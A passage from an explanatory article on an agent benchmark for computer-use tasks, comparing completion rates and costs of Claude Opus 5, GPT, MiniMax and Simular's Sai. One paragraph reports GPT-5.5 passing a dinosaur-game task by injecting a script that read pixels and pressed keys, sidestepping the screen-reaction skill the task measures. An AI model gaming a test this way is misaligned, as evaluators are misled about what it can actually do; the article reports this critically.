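Since then, the best completion rate has roughly doubled, taking the usual approach well past 20% within months. Even the lower entry for Claude Opus 5 is 11 percentage points above Opus 4.8. More reasoning also helped. Between the lowest and highest effort settings, the completion rate rose from 22.3% to 31.4% in one set of Opus 5 entries and appears to have risen from 18.8% to 44.3% in the other. Changes to the tasks and grading may explain part of the improvement since June, but those changes are unlikely to explain all of it because several developers' models improved.

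We can't tell from the scores whether larger models caused the rise, because new models also come with different training and better harnesses. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash finished 26.9% of the tasks, compared with 4.6% for M3 in June, though developers usually give the name "Flash" to smaller, faster models. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra had a higher partial score than GPT-5.6 Sol and took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75.

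Sai's results give some support to a different approach, which Simular calls neuro-symbolic, a term for systems that combine a neural network with explicit rules or programs. Sai cost $15.70 per task, or about $56 per finished task. That is less than a sixth of what Claude Opus 4.8 cost per finished task, and Sai finished more tasks. But Simular tested its own agent and helped to develop the benchmark, and newer general models finish more tasks than Sai.

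The objection that agents avoid the interface is harder to dismiss. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to services. One task uses Chrome's built-in dinosaur game to test whether an agent can react to a moving screen. GPT-5.5 passed by inserting a script that read the pixels and pressed the keys for it. The solution was clever, but it is no evidence that the model could react to moving objects in a program that doesn't accept scripts.

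Snorkel AI doesn't break down its current scores by task length, so it is also unclear whether the newer models can finish the longest tasks. Claude Opus 5 appears to have finished 43 tasks, and all of them could be among the 91 that take a person less than 163 minutes.
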